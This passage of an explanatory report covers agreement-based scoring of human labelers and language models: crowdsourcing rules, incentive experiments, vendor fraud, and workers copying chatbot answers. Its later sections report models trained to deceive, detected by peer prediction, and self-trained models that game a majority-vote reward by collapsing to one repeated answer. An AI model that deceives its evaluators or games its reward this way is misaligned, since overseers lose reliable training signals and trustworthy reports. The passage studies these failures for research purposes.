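That risk was one reason the team behind the Python course on Coursera didn't plant submissions. Staff could make the planted papers harder to spot by grading more papers to use, but even with 25, each would still have 12 graders, and staff would have graded a quarter of the class's work. Paid workers can also learn to recognize gold questions that an operator reuses.

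## Paying labelers on data-annotation platforms

Gold questions cost money to write and to replace once workers learn to recognize them, so annotation platforms offered a cheaper check. They gave the same item to several workers, treated the majority's answer as correct, and let the customer withhold pay or further work from those who answered differently.

### How Mechanical Turk scored agreement

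Several of the experiments above used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Its customers, called requesters, posted tasks and approved or rejected each worker's submission. Workers received money only for approved work, as Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* explains, though approval became automatic if the requester didn't act in time.

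Requesters could automatically approve or reject work using a rule called SimplePlurality, which Amazon's *HIT Review Policies* describes. For each question, the software looked for an answer that enough workers shared. It then gave each worker an agreement score, the percentage of questions with a shared answer on which she had given that answer. The requester could set a minimum score for approval and a score below which the software rejected the work.

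Amazon illustrated the scores with three workers who answered four questions.

| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat | sweater | coat | coat |
| B | blue | blue | green | blue |
| C | large | large | large | large |
| D | Furry | fur | furr | None |
| Agreement score | 100% | 66% | 66% | |

Suppose the item was a large blue sweater. Worker 2 then got all three scored questions right but has the same score as Worker 3, who got two wrong. Worker 1, who mistook the sweater for a coat, has a perfect score. If the requester approves work at 80% and rejects it below 70%, only Worker 1 gets paid, and "coat" goes into the data.

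Question D had no accepted answer because the software compared the exact text, so "fur" and "furr" didn't match. Amazon advised requesters not to use the rule for free-form answers.

Disagreement had milder consequences for workers in the three examples in Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases*. In one, three workers each screened 20 photos, five of which were gold questions. A worker earned approval by getting at least four of the five right, and agreement was used only to settle the labels of the other 15 photos. In another, if two workers put a product in different categories, this triggered a request for a third opinion. The requester paid for the extra label, and neither worker lost pay for disagreeing.

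### How Toloka turned agreement into bans

Toloka, another labeling platform, recommended majority voting to customers who couldn't keep adding gold questions. If three out of five workers chose the same answer, the customer could assume it was correct, according to Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* ("Tolokers" are the workers). The share of a worker's answers that matched the majority could then determine her skill rating, access to tasks and rewards. In 2023, Toloka included majority voting in two of its three ready-made sets of quality controls.

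Toloka's *Majority vote* gives an example of a rule that bans a worker from a project if she has given at least three answers and fewer than 65% of them match the majority. The rule uses up to ten answers, and only the customer can see the reason for the ban. A harsher rule in a Toloka code example rejects everything a worker has submitted to a batch if she has given at least ten answers and fewer than 60% match the majority.

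The 65% rule would be unfair to honest workers in the example where 90% of items are good and graders are right 80% of the time. The table compares an honest worker with one who labels everything "good" without looking, when five workers label each item and the other four are honest.

| | Answers that match the majority | Chance of a ban, if the customer checks once after ten answers | Chance of a ban, if the software checks after every answer from the third to the tenth |
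|---|---|---|---|
| Honest worker | 81% | 10% | 28% |
| Always "good" | 89% | 2% | 10% |

The rule is three to six times as likely to ban the honest worker as the careless one. Waiting for more answers would protect the honest worker from a run of bad luck, but it wouldn't catch the careless worker, who matches the majority more often. Gold questions would catch the careless worker if enough of them were bad items. Toloka suggested combining the rule with gold questions so that a customer with a limited budget for gold questions could still identify cheaters.

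A customer who banned too many honest workers might not have noticed. Toloka described a ban rate below 20% over two days as good and a higher one as a possible sign of badly chosen settings, so the 10% in the table would have counted as good.

Toloka warned customers about another way the rule could reward empty answers. Suppose workers have to choose at least three of twenty categories for a picture, or report that it didn't load. Careful workers will rarely choose exactly the same categories, so there is usually no majority and the software ignores the item. Most of the items that count will be those where everyone reported that the picture didn't load, and some of those reports may come from workers clicking through as fast as they can.

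The rule also worked slowly, because it took effect only when all the workers assigned to an item had answered. A fast and careless worker could finish many tasks before the software had other answers to compare hers with. Even if she was then banned, her answers stayed in the data unless the customer paid to have the tasks redone. Whoever controls most of the votes on an item also decides who gets penalized, so Toloka allows each person only one account on its annotation platform and permanently bans anyone who has more.

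### Why operators wanted a consensus

If five workers who are each right 80% of the time vote on an item with two possible labels, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time.

An operator can get the same accuracy for less money by continuing to ask workers until one answer is ahead by a fixed number of votes, δ. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Full Characterization of Adaptively Strong Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing*, analyze this method, which they say many operators use as a rule of thumb. With two possible answers and workers of accuracy *q*, the chance that the winning answer is correct is

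*q*^δ ÷ (*q*^δ + (1 − *q*)^δ)

If each labeler is right 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8) and voting stops when one answer leads by two votes, the chance that the leading answer is correct is 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or 94%. Easy items need only two votes and disputed ones need more. The average is just under three, compared with five for the simple majority.

This is a good argument for collecting several labels, but not for making pay depend on them, since an operator could accept the majority's label and still pay all five workers. The argument for withholding pay is about effort and fraud. Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, writing for the research-recruitment company CloudResearch, say that academics are often reluctant to reject submissions, partly out of concern for workers. They argue that accepting clearly fraudulent work lets dishonest workers keep exploiting the system.

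### Experiments with paid workers

In the early 2010s, researchers used small payments on Mechanical Turk to test whether rewarding agreement improves labels. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared many financial and social incentives for workers classifying a website's content. According to Faltings and colleagues, schemes based on agreement worked best. Workers were more accurate when the scheme made them think about how others would respond and paid them for it. Shaw and colleagues concluded that thinking about other people's answers made workers more objective.

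Huang and Fu (2013) asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known answer. Workers also did better when simply told that the researchers would use their answers to evaluate other people, which suggests that money wasn't the only thing that helped.

Rao, Huang and Fu, in *What Will Others Choose?*, found a similar advantage on a harder task. In April 2013, they showed workers five photographs taken inside a building and asked them to mark on a floor plan where each was taken. The job paid $0.15. They told 50 workers that pay depended on marking close to the true location, and 53 that it depended on marking close to where most other workers had. After removing workers who had marked spots outside the building or nearly the same spot every time, they had 41 left in the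 first group and 43 in the second.

Workers who expected to be compared with the majority were more accurate on average across the five photographs. Their answers also clustered more tightly, with an average distance to the center about 16% smaller. The reported *p*-value for accuracy is below 0.001, but it was calculated as if the five photographs were independent evidence. The same workers marked all five, so a few unusually good workers in one group could have raised its accuracy on every photograph.

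Rao and colleagues suggest that the majority reward may have driven away people who didn't want to make an effort. Their figures offer little support for this, because they had to remove almost the same share of workers from both groups (18% and 19%). They also suggest that workers looked harder for clues that others would notice too.

That second explanation would also account for the result for the fifth photograph, which had the fewest clues. It showed an exit sign pointing to an exit around the corner. Many workers assumed the exit was at the sign and placed the pin in the wrong part of the building. That area was the most popular choice under both rewards, but a larger share of workers chose it when they expected to be compared with the majority. Rao and colleagues warn that workers may abandon a correct answer if they think a wrong one will seem more obvious to everyone else.

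### When workers share a bias

In most of these tasks, no answer was much more common than the others, so workers couldn't do well by guessing what others would say. Faltings and colleagues deliberately gave workers a shared reason to guess wrong. They asked workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars visible in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34, but the researchers told some workers that earlier images had contained 60 on average.

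They ran each version of the task in two batches of 50 and discarded answers from people who had already seen the photograph. The table shows how far the average answer was from 34.

| Payment | No hint | After the hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05, whatever the answer | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| $0.01, whatever the answer | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| $0.01, plus $0.04 for being within one of another worker's count | 0.3 | 3.3 |
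| $0.01, plus $0.01 for a match near the hinted average or $0.06 for a match elsewhere | Not tested | 0.8 |

The last row shows a simplified version of the peer truth serum, which pays more for a match when the answer is unexpected. After the misleading hint, it reduced the error by 85% compared with a flat $0.05 (*p* = 0.009). Its advantage over the plain matching bonus was also large but less certain (*p* = 0.06).

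The plain matching bonus looks weaker. It did better than a flat $0.05, but the difference was not statistically significant after the hint, and workers paid a flat $0.01 made smaller errors than workers offered the bonus in both columns. Faltings and colleagues ran the $0.01 version to see whether the higher advertised price had attracted different workers. They don't think it had, but the versions ran at different times, so differences between the workers could explain some of the results.

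The peer truth serum's bonus may also have acted as a hint. A worker who hears that a match near the previous average pays $0.01 and a match elsewhere pays $0.06 has reason to distrust the average. This is useful if the operator knows which way workers are biased, but operators often don't. However, the bonus did no harm when the average given as a hint was 34, the correct answer.

The Bayesian truth serum, a more elaborate rule that pays people partly for predicting how others will answer, backfired. Faltings and colleagues explained it to workers with the text that Shaw and colleagues had used. The average error was between 7.2 and 11.7, and the share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%. Operators who pay a few cents per item can't expect workers to study a complicated rule.

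### What a rejection costs a worker

These experiments offered bonuses for agreement, whereas workers on Mechanical Turk and Toloka could also lose pay or access under the platforms' rules. The difference may matter. Faltings and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Christopher Harris, the designer of ClueMeIn, in which workers rated how well résumés fit a job. Harris tried rewarding workers who agreed with a human resources expert and punishing those who disagreed, and the bonuses worked best.

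A worker whose submission was rejected on Mechanical Turk lost the payment for that task. As CloudResearch explains, the rejection also lowered her approval rating, which could disqualify her from later work. Rejections lowered newcomers' ratings the most. If one requester rejected ten submissions, a worker with 1,000 approved submissions would see her rating fall from 100% to 99%, while a worker with 20 would see hers fall to 67%.

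Workers responded by rating requesters on sites such as Turkopticon, where they warned each other about people who rejected a lot of work or gave no reason. CloudResearch advised requesters that mass rejections could damage their reputation there. The ratings gave workers some protection, but only against requesters who cared about attracting them again. They also couldn't help a worker identify an unfair majority rule unless she knew the other workers' answers.

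Workers at newer companies have similar complaints. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among these workers' problems. A worker who doesn't know how the company measures quality can't improve by its standard, and her safest choice may be to give the answer she expects others to give.

### Quality failures at AI-data vendors

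Much of the paid labeling for AI has moved from open marketplaces to companies that recruit workers and sell finished data to AI developers. These companies have had serious problems with careless and fraudulent work.

Scale AI ran a program called "Bulba Experts" that was supposed to employ specialists to train Google's AI systems. Contributors flooded it with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and incorrect information, according to a Futurism report on internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. Scale may have caught some of this spam before it reached Google.

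Platforms that try to catch bad workers also make mistakes. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale had left project files open to anyone with the link. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that the files included lists of workers marked as "cheating" and others whom the company had "mistakenly banned". This at least shows that Scale reviewed some bans and recognized that they were wrong.

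In China, poor labeling often starts with subcontracting. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the country's trade in training data, describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully labeled and the rest was padding. A buyer who inspected only the first batch would have missed the padding, but checking five items drawn at random from the whole order would almost certainly have revealed it.

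Huxiu reports that buyers have begun to test data by training a model with and without one vendor's data, and that they permanently drop vendors whose data doesn't help. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) adds that AI developers now calculate what they get for their money and have blacklisted suppliers whose data they found in disarray.

This test is much better than agreement at catching vendors who deliver consistent but useless labels. But it applies to a whole delivery, so the vendor can't use it to identify careless workers. Vendors can also game it. According to the first Huxiu article, some sell packages of questions that closely resemble those in public tests. Such a package could raise a model's test scores without making the model more useful.

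The tests can be faulty. The second article reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems meant to have reliable answers, and that 59.4% of the 138 problems examined had substantial flaws. A company that scored workers or models against those answers would have marked some correct work as wrong.

Vendors that sell expert work rely less on votes. iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project at the data company Mercor. Several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Workers would be unlikely to write the same answer independently, so a majority rule would be useless here.

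Katya also had to install monitoring software. Mercor suspended the project two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation. Such sudden endings weaken one of the main incentives platforms have used, continued access to work, because it can motivate people to be careful only if they expect the work to continue.

Review by another person works only if that person actually does it. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some workers who rate OpenAI's chatbot cheated by using AI.

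### When there is no correct answer

All of these methods treat disagreement as a sign that someone made a mistake. That is reasonable if workers are counting phones, but people can honestly disagree about whether a remark is offensive or which of two chatbot answers is better. Toloka told customers not to use its majority rule for questions such as "Which image do you like best?"

Clear instructions remove only some of this disagreement. The trained staff on the Coursera design course often graded the same work differently, even with a rubric.

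Suppose 30% of people find a remark offensive. If five people chosen at random label it, the majority will call it inoffensive 84% of the time. With 15 labelers, the figure rises to 95%. More labels therefore make the final answer look more reliable but less likely to reveal that 30% of people object. A company that wants to know whether a chatbot will upset many of its users needs that percentage rather than the majority's answer.

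Paying for agreement then discourages people from reporting their reaction. Suppose one worker in five belongs to a group that finds 30% of the remarks offensive, nobody else objects to those remarks, and everyone agrees about the rest. Five randomly chosen workers label each remark. Under Toloka's 65% rule, checked once after ten answers, the chances are as follows.

| | Answers that match the majority | Chance of a ban |
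|---|---|---|
| Workers in the group | 75% | 21% |
| All other workers | 99% | Practically zero |

Every worker here is honest and careful, but the rule removes a fifth of the group after ten remarks. The next majority vote then includes fewer people who would object, so the remaining objectors match it less often and are more likely to be banned. They can avoid a ban by labeling the remarks as everyone else does. Whether they are banned or conform, agreement rises and real objections disappear from the data.

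Preferences between chatbot answers can cause trouble even without distinct groups of workers. If people split 60/40 on every pair of answers, an honest worker matches the majority of five workers only 70% of the time, and the same rule would ban about a third of all workers. The majority of the five would pick the less popular answer in 32% of pairs, so a model trained on those labels would learn many preferences that most people don't have.

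An operator can avoid this by basing a worker's pay on questions with clear answers, which test whether she is paying attention. Her opinions can then go into the data whether or not anyone shares them. This costs more than a majority rule, and a worker might still answer the clear questions carefully and enter her opinions at random.

AI-data vendors have tried to make judgments of quality less personal by writing down what counts as good. After the project on ideal answers ended, Mercor offered Katya work rating users' conversations with a chatbot on set criteria, such as whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. According to iFeng, there is no objective test of whether advertising copy or a financial analysis is good, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define what good means.

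Detailed criteria make raters more consistent and give a worker something to cite if a reviewer marks her down. But whoever writes the criteria still has to decide what tone is suitable. If that person prefers formal answers, raters who follow the criteria will agree that formal answers are better, even if many users prefer friendlier ones.

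## When labelers use language models, and when models are the labelers

Workers who paste every item into a chatbot will agree with one another, so a reward for agreement pays them even though none of them has looked at the items.

Suppose again that 90% of items are good and that people are right 80% of the time. A language model is also right 80% of the time, makes mistakes independently of people, and always gives the same answer to the same item. The table shows what an average worker in each pair earns per item.

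| Rule | Two honest workers | One honest worker, one copier | Two copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.385 |
| Peer truth serum | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The last two rules pay nothing to workers who label everything "good", but they pay about six times as much to a pair who copy the model's answers as to an honest pair. The model's answers vary with the item, so the copiers agree far more often than they would by chance.

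Copying also spreads more easily than grade inflation did on CrowdGrader, where giving everyone a 10 helped a student only once more than half of the class did it. A worker who copies while everyone else works honestly earns as much as they do without the effort, and her pay rises with each additional worker who copies.

When most workers copy the same model, the operator loses the benefit of asking several people. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and three of them copy the same model, the majority is always the model's answer, and its accuracy falls from 94% to 80%. Gold questions wouldn't expose the copiers, because they get as many right as honest workers.

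### How many workers use models

The newest measurement comes from surveys, not labeling tasks. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin asked 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They recruited some through Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and others through Mechanical Turk. Their software recorded what people typed, copied and pasted.

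They flagged anyone who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text into every open-ended question, or admitted using a model. In the standard survey, this flagged 8% of people on Prolific (4 of 50) and 84% on Mechanical Turk (41 of 49). They asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI and flagged none of them, but a difference of four people could easily be chance.

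About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The Mechanical Turk figure may therefore not describe 41 separate workers. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used a model.

Earlier estimates fell between these extremes. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarize text. These rates don't establish a trend because the studies used different tasks and detection methods.

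The suspected users' answers were unusually alike. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153 participants. Alan Turing and Leonardo da Vinci came up repeatedly.

But only 67% of suspected users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood the survey, compared with 91% of the others. Three current chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest. Most labeling tasks consist of clicking on answers, so the survey can't show how many labelers copy a model's choices.

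Blocking copy and paste didn't solve the problem. In a separate group of 51 Mechanical Turk workers, Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27% may still have used a language model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data.

### Scoring what a model's answer can't explain

A label such as "toxic" has no writing style to analyze and may take one click to enter, so it gives little evidence of whether a person or a model chose it. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) instead look for agreement between workers that a model's answers can't explain.

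The operator first runs the items through a model herself and sorts them into groups by its answer. Within each group, she applies a version of correlated agreement, the rule that treats two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance. For the group in which the model answered *k*, she calculates

Δ(*i*, *j*, *k*) = *P*(*i*, *j* | *k*) − *P*(*i* | *k*) × *P*(*j* | *k*)

This is the formula for ordinary correlated agreement, except that it uses only the items in group *k*. As before, *S* is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise. A worker's score for an item is then

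score = *S*(her answer, a peer's answer to the same item) − *S*(her answer, that peer's answer to another item in the group)

The operator averages these scores within each group and weights the groups by size.

In the running example, the model labels 74% of items "good". A labeler who copies the model says "good" to every item in that group, so she agrees with any peer as often on different items as on the same item, and she scores zero. The same happens in the group the model labels "bad".

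Honest workers still agree beyond chance, because they tend to notice the same mistakes by the model. They average 0.019 per item in the "good" group and 0.153 in the "bad" group, or about 0.054 overall, only slightly less than the 0.065 they would earn without the grouping. But an honest worker who happened to agree with the model on every item would also score zero.

Real models don't always give the same answer to the same question, and the operator may not know which model the workers use. Zhang and colleagues asked five models the same questions three times each. Sorting by one set of a model's answers weakened the link between its other answers and people's labels but didn't remove it. People still agreed with each other more than with the model, as long as the operator used the same model as the copiers.

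This protects against workers who copy or guess on some or all items, but not against workers who judge an item honestly and then combine their answer with the model's, for instance by reporting "toxic" if either answer is "toxic". Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because it takes more work than honest labeling.

They tested the method on two sets of real labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people recruited through Prolific had compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale.

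Nobody knew which of these workers had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement within groups |
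|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Sorting by the model's answer barely helped with the comments but helped a lot with the preferences. On the preferences, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less in the tenth of trials where the mixture of cheaters hurt it most, so it tended to rank cheaters above real workers in those trials. The new method's corresponding figure was 0.77.

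The operator can save money by running only some items through the model. Running half the items was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and running a fifth was sometimes enough. If she doesn't know which model the workers use, she can score each worker against several models and keep the lowest score.

The method adds less when few workers copy or when the copiers use different models, because older methods can then detect the copiers as outliers. The table also shows a favorable case, because the operator and the copiers both used GPT-4. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate people's judgments more closely. No worker's pay depended on the score, so the test couldn't show how workers would adapt to it.

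### Peer prediction for language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to score language models themselves. They want to compare and train models on questions too hard for any trusted judge, human or machine.

Several models answer the same question. A separate scoring model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one model's answer (the target), first from the question alone and then after reading another model's answer (the source). The source earns

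score = log *P*(target's answer | source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, the source earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. The operator repeats this for every pair of answers and adds up the scores.

The source doesn't have to match the target, because a correct explanation of a tricky problem can also make a common mistake easier to predict. The answers were typically 300–1,000 words long, so the score depended mostly on the reasoning rather than the final answer.

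Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. With many models answering and many scoring, the result holds approximately even if their beliefs differ. The proof doesn't cover models that work together to deceive.

In their training experiment, they collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and hid the correct answers from the scoring system. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Having a model with 7 billion parameters rate the answers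 directly worked less well.

The experiment shows that the score can undo deceptive training, but not that it can make an ordinary model more truthful. Training with the score had little effect on models that hadn't been taught to deceive. Most of the answers were also honest, because only one of the four models that supplied them had instructions to deceive.

In other tests, the researchers told one copy of a model to answer honestly and another to answer deceptively, then checked which scored higher. They tried 36 combinations of scoring model and answering model. In 35 of them, the honest copy scored higher on more than half of the questions, with the share ranging from just over 50% to 81%. An operator would need many questions to tell the two apart reliably.

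Weaker scoring models often worked better. A strong model can predict much of the target's answer from the question alone, so the source's answer makes less difference to its prediction. With a scoring model of 500 million parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With 7 billion parameters it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. Asking that larger model to judge the answers directly gave a correlation of 0.24. Peer prediction is therefore most useful when the answering models are much stronger than any judge the operator trusts.

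The correlation between average scores and average accuracy across topics also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities.

Honest answers could also score lower than deceptive ones when deception was common. With four answering models and a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, honest answers scored higher when one answering model was deceptive but lower when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter scoring model, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Even when deception was common, a deceptive model would generally have raised its score by switching to honest answers if the others had not changed.

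In these tests of deception, instructions fixed each model's behavior in advance, whereas people in the experiment with M&M's and gummy bears watched each other and chose what to report. The tests show whether the score can detect deception, but not what models would learn to do if they all trained on the score for a long time.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

Researchers have run long training experiments with a simpler reward. A model generates perhaps 32 answers to a problem, and the software treats the most common one as correct. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches that one and 0 otherwise. The software then adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely, and repeats the process with new problems.

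*TTRL* (2025) applied this method to test questions without using their answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this raised the accuracy of one model's majority vote on 500 math problems from 66% to 85%.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training on the reward at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. At its best, it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. But on the hardest of their three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

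Giving the same answer to everything is an uninformative equilibrium: the model's answers always agree with each other, so it earns the full reward. Other experiments had mixed results.

| Training | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Math model, 17,398 competition problems (Shafayat and colleagues) | Reached 75% of the final performance of training on correct answers | Collapsed |
| Same model, 12,000 easier problems (Shafayat and colleagues) | Matched the peak of training on correct answers | Collapsed after more than two passes through the problems |
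| General model, science problems (Rahman and colleagues) | Temporary gains | Collapsed after 500 steps |
| General model, math problems (Wilson and colleagues) | Majority answer right on 77% of test problems, up from 75%; correct answers gave 85% | Not reported beyond 20 steps |

The third row comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which found that only models with extra mathematical training benefited from the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with several rewards based on a model's own confidence or consistency. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how often the model's preferred answers were right at the start.

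Some of the gains may have little to do with agreement. Most of the successful experiments used Qwen models, and Wilson and colleagues note that these can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

A model can also settle on a wrong answer on one problem without collapsing completely. If it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, the wrong answer will usually win the vote, and each round of training makes it more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more frequent as problems get harder.

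The accuracy of the rewards can hide this. Suppose 12 of 32 answers give the same wrong number and the other 20 are all wrong in different ways. The software rewards the 12 and correctly gives the other 20 nothing, so 63% of its rewards are right even though it has taught the model a mistake. In one experiment, *TRUER* (2026) found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors late in training.

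Wilson and colleagues explain why training can still help when many majority answers are wrong. Each update draws on hundreds of problems. Mistakes on different problems tend to push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while correct answers push it in a more consistent direction.

They tested this by corrupting correct rewards and comparing the direction of the resulting update with the direction that correct rewards produce. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the value stayed at about 1. When they reversed 20% using a rule based on the length of the answer, it fell to 0.29, and when they reversed 31% this way, it was negative.

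Mistakes shared across problems are therefore much more harmful to training than random ones. This is different from workers copying each other, which produces a shared mistake about a single item. A wrong majority on one problem may do little harm to training if errors on other problems cancel it out, but a company that buys labels receives the wrong label.

These experiments also differ from human grading because one model casts all the votes, so each update changes how every vote is cast. Students in a class give up on honest grading one at a time, and some may hold out.

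The operator can also save copies of the model during training and go back to the best one, which she couldn't do with a class. Shafayat and colleagues found that having the correct answers to 1% of the problems was enough to identify roughly when to stop. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse.

Another option is to take the majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model being trained can't change the standard it is rewarded for meeting. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training more stable and worked about as well. But in an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the frozen copy's labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones yet gave the model a much weaker training signal toward correct answers.

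*JURY-RL* (2026) uses the majority vote only to propose an answer, and uses a formal proof to decide whether to reward it. This prevents the model from earning the full reward by repeating one answer, but it works only for problems whose answers a computer can prove, so it can't be used to decide which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

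## Combining the reports and judging the result

Once several people or models have judged the same item, the operator has to combine their reports into a single grade or label. Then she has to find out how good the result is, usually without knowing the right answer for most items.

### Averages, medians and votes

If five graders give an essay 5, 6, 6, 7 and 10, the mean is 6.8 and the median is 6. Extreme scores affect the median less than the mean, but if all five graders are careful and their errors follow a bell curve, the median is typically about 20% further from the true grade than the mean.

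The choice matters because operators rarely have many grades to combine. Paul, Shah and colleagues reviewed 87 studies in *Optimizing Peer Grading* (2025) and found that the most common number of graders per submission was three. They concluded that accuracy improves little beyond five or six graders.

The usual way to combine labels is a majority vote, which ignores how common each label is. Suppose again that 90% of items are good and workers are right 80% of the time. If two of three workers label an item "bad", the vote labels it "bad", but such an item is good 69% of the time. Good items are so common that two workers are more likely to have mislabeled a good item than to have correctly labeled a bad one.

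Dawid and Skene's 1979 method takes this into account by estimating how common each label is and how often each worker gives each label to each type of item. Like the grader model described earlier, it repeats its calculations until the estimates settle. In the example, it would label the item "good". An operator searching for bad items might still prefer the vote, which catches 90% of them, because only 51% of bad items get a "bad" from all three workers.

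*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated workers who were more accurate on one of two categories, with three labels per item. Dawid and Skene's method found the right label 88% of the time, and majority voting 79%. Yet few researchers use it. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those that had labels to combine, 68 used majority voting, two used Dawid and Skene's method, and 92 didn't make clear what they did.

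Neither method gives a reliable measure of confidence. If two labels are equally common and workers are independently right 80% of the time, the majority in a 4–1 vote is right 98% of the time, although its vote share is only 80%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 sets of human labels and found that vote shares understated the chance that the chosen label was right, while Dawid and Skene's method overstated it. One likely reason is that Dawid and Skene's method treats workers' mistakes as independent, so it counts a shared mistake as strong evidence. Mixing the two methods' probabilities and rescaling them against known labels cut the average error in the vote's confidence from 12.0 to 8.5 percentage points.

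### Correcting for harsh and generous graders

Piech and colleagues used the 63,199 peer grades from Coursera's design course to test whether a model of the graders could beat the median. Their basic model treats each grade as the sum of a true score, the grader's bias and random error. It also estimates each grader's reliability, meaning how small her random errors are. It assumes that true scores and biases follow bell curves, with biases averaging zero across all graders.

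These assumptions keep the model from drawing strong conclusions from a few grades. Suppose biases are typically 5 points and random errors 10 points, and the five grades a student gives average 8 points above the estimated true scores. The model estimates her bias at about 4.4 points and treats the rest as random error.

A second version used a grader's bias on one assignment to help estimate their bias on the next, since the two biases had a correlation of 0.33. A third version gave more weight to graders whose own work had scored well.

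Piech and colleagues ran the test on submissions that had each been graded by about 160 students. They repeatedly drew four of a submission's grades at random, combined them, and compared the result with the average of all its grades. They estimated each grader's bias from other submissions. The table compares the median with the third version of the model.

| | First run, median | First run, model | Second run, median | Second run, model |
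|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in points out of 100 | 7.95 | 5.30 | 6.43 | 4.73 |
| Within 10 points | 81% | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| Largest error | 43 | 30 | 36 | 26 |

The model reduced the typical error by 33% in the first run and 26% in the second, although Piech and colleagues give the second figure as 31%. Correcting for bias accounted for about 95% of the gain. Estimating each grader's reliability added little, because four or five grades are too few to show whether a student grades erratically or was just unlucky. In tests on artificial data, these estimates helped noticeably only when students graded more than ten assignments.

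The model also estimates the uncertainty of each grade. After all the grades were in, 54% of submissions still had uncertain grades, and Piech and colleagues suggest assigning extra graders to these.

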